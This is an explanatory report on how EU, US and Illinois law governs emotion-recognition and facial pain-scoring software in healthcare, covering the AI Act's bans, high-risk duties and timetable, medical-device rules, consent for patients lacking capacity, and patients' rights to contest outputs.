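Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not stop a doctor from using emotion recognition on a patient, even though the hospital is the doctor's workplace. A camera in a care home will also film the staff. The European Commission accepts that this is sometimes unavoidable, but the home must take steps to avoid screening employees and make sure the readings do not harm them.

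The ban protects patients when they are employees, students or job applicants. The Commission's examples of emotion recognition include inferring that an employee is unhappy from a frown or the lack of a smile. A shop therefore may not use software to rate the cheerfulness of an assistant with Parkinson's disease, and a company may not use emotion recognition in a video interview with an applicant who has schizophrenia. The ban does not protect customers. A bank may use cameras to look for suspicious customers, so software could misread the masked face of a man with Parkinson's disease and draw attention to him.

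Under the medical exception, the Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices that carry the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An employer may not use the exception to screen staff for depression or burnout, but a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is allowed. The same reasoning should allow such a tool for an employee with schizophrenia who has trouble recognising emotion in faces.

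### High-risk systems and the new timetable

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy standards. Their training data must also be suitably representative of the people they intend the system to be used on. Software for a dementia ward would be unlikely to meet that requirement if it were trained only on the faces of people without dementia.

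Under the Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, a system remains high-risk even if a doctor checks every result. It also doesn't matter who sees the result, and the draft's high-risk examples include a smartwatch that tells only its wearer whether they are sad or bored. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports in its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

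These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The ban and the duty to tell people about emotion recognition kept their dates:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
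| High-risk duties, emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect for its type is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a low-mood program in 2029 that had gone on sale in 2027, and the maker would not have to meet those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage improvement, since a company that retrained its network on patients' faces might count as having significantly changed the design and lose the exemption.

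The July regulation also lets companies use sensitive personal data, which would include recordings that reveal a person's illness, to find and correct bias in their software. They may do so only if other data, such as computer-generated faces, would not be good enough. They must delete the recordings afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else, so this rule will not produce the shared collection of patients' faces that the field lacks.

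General AI models raise a further difficulty because their makers do not sell them as emotion readers. Under the Act, a clinic that adapts such a model to assess patients' moods can become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on the maker's duties. The Act does not cover personal use, so a daughter who uploads a photograph of her father and asks how he feels has no duties under it.

### What patients must be told

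Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. The duty applies whether the software analyses a face live or from a recording, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Organisations do not have to explain why they use the software. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to *EU AI Act update*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, giving notice does not in itself make the use lawful.

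A wall notice does little to inform a resident who cannot read it or soon forgets it. Staff could tell her each time the system is used and also inform her family. The duty to inform does not cover software that detects pain, even when a camera scans a resident's face all day, because the Act does not count pain as an emotion.

### Medical-device law

A different law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, covers software that scores pain or hypomimia if its maker intends it for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. If doctors will use the output to decide on diagnosis or treatment, the software generally needs approval from an independent body before sale, and the maker has to supply clinical evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing how the regulation classifies software, which could change which programs need that approval.

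That approval also affects a device's status under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires an outside assessment. A pain score used to choose painkillers would normally meet both conditions, as would a hypomimia score used to adjust levodopa. Both would then be high-risk from 2 August 2028, although neither is emotion recognition.

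Software that reports low mood to help doctors diagnose depression would be high-risk both as a medical device and as an emotion recognition system. Its maker follows the medical-device procedure under the July regulation. On a literal reading, though, the earlier date of December 2027 applies because the software is also an emotion recognition system.

The United States has no equivalent category for emotion recognition. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise doctors, but not those that analyse medical images or signals. A program that scores a patient's face on video would therefore normally need FDA review. The FDA created a new device class for PainChek, so later makers of similar pain software can use a simpler route by showing that their product is substantially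 equivalent to an existing one.

The same law exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. A watch that reports its wearer's mood could therefore go on sale in the United States without FDA review, while the EU would treat it as high-risk. American regulators examine medical claims more closely than claims about emotion, but a carer may act on an unreviewed mood reading as readily as on a reviewed one.

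### Illinois

Illinois restricts emotion recognition in therapy more than the EU does. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or talk to clients as a therapist would. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent to record or transcribe sessions for this purpose. The fine is up to $10,000 for each violation.

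The law has no medical exception like the EU's, and its restriction depends more on who uses the software than on how accurate it is. A psychologist who used software to rate blunted affect during therapy would take a legal risk, even if the program measured only movement, because clinicians assess affect as part of a mental state examination. But the law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist could probably use the same program, and a neurologist measuring hypomimia is not providing therapy.

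### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from Azure Face, the service the Okayama researchers had used to analyse photographs of people with Parkinson's disease. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Natasha Crampton, then the company's chief responsible AI officer, gave three reasons: scientists do not agree on what emotions are, inferences may not carry over to other uses, regions and groups of people, and the technology raises privacy concerns.

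Microsoft also withdrew estimates of age, gender and several visible features, including smiles. This policy is stricter than the EU's, which allows software to count smiles. A smile score is a poor measure of what a patient feels, but it could be useful for measuring hypomimia. Microsoft kept some of these functions for accessibility, for instance in an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The decision was voluntary and applied only to Microsoft, so emotion labels are still available from other companies.

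### Who agrees for a person who lacks capacity

National law determines who can consent to care. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to assume that an adult can make a decision unless it is shown that they can't, and to assess each decision separately. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. A woman with dementia may therefore be able to consent to a three-second scan of her face but not to continuous filming in her bedroom.

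If she cannot decide, her daughter can decide for her only if the mother gave her a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare while still having capacity, or if a court has appointed her. Otherwise the professional responsible for the care decides in the woman's best interests, taking account of her wishes and the views of people close to her. The professional must also consider whether something less restrictive would work. A brief pain check while staff help her out of bed may work as well as a camera that runs all night.

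Research on patients who lack the capacity to consent has stricter rules. In England and Wales, researchers must ask someone who knows the patient, or an independent person, whether the patient would have wanted to take part. In EU trials of medical devices, a legal representative must consent, and researchers must respect a patient's clear refusal. The trial must also require participants who lack capacity and must usually offer them some prospect of benefit. These rules protect patients but make it harder to test software on people with advanced dementia, who would be most exposed to its mistakes.

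Masking, the reduced facial expression common in Parkinson's disease, can distort the assessment of a patient's capacity to make decisions. In an experiment by Tickle-Degnen and colleagues, clinicians judged patients with heavier masking to be less mentally capable. A patient could lose the chance to refuse emotion software because an assessor misread the same symptom that makes the software unreliable. Allowing extra time for answers and holding the assessment when levodopa is working would reduce that risk.

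### What a patient can contest

Under EU data protection law, patients can ask for a copy of the data a hospital holds about them and have errors corrected. A "sad" label is difficult to correct, because the hospital can reply that it accurately records the program's output. A patient who did not feel sad could instead ask staff to note this next to the label.

Patients also have some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. This protection is weaker when a nurse reads a pain score and decides whether to give a painkiller. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and a patient might argue the same about a pain score that staff always follow.

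The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects a person. This right covers emotion recognition but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a patient whose doctor prescribed an antidepressant partly because of a low-mood score could ask for an explanation. A patient who went without a painkiller because of a low pain score could not, although that mistake might do more harm. Anyone who believes that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the national authority.

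Relatives can also check the maker's instructions. If a nursing home used PainChek's facial scan on a resident with Parkinson's disease, against the company's US guidance, and recorded "no pain", the family would have specific grounds to ask for a new assessment and to complain if the home refused.
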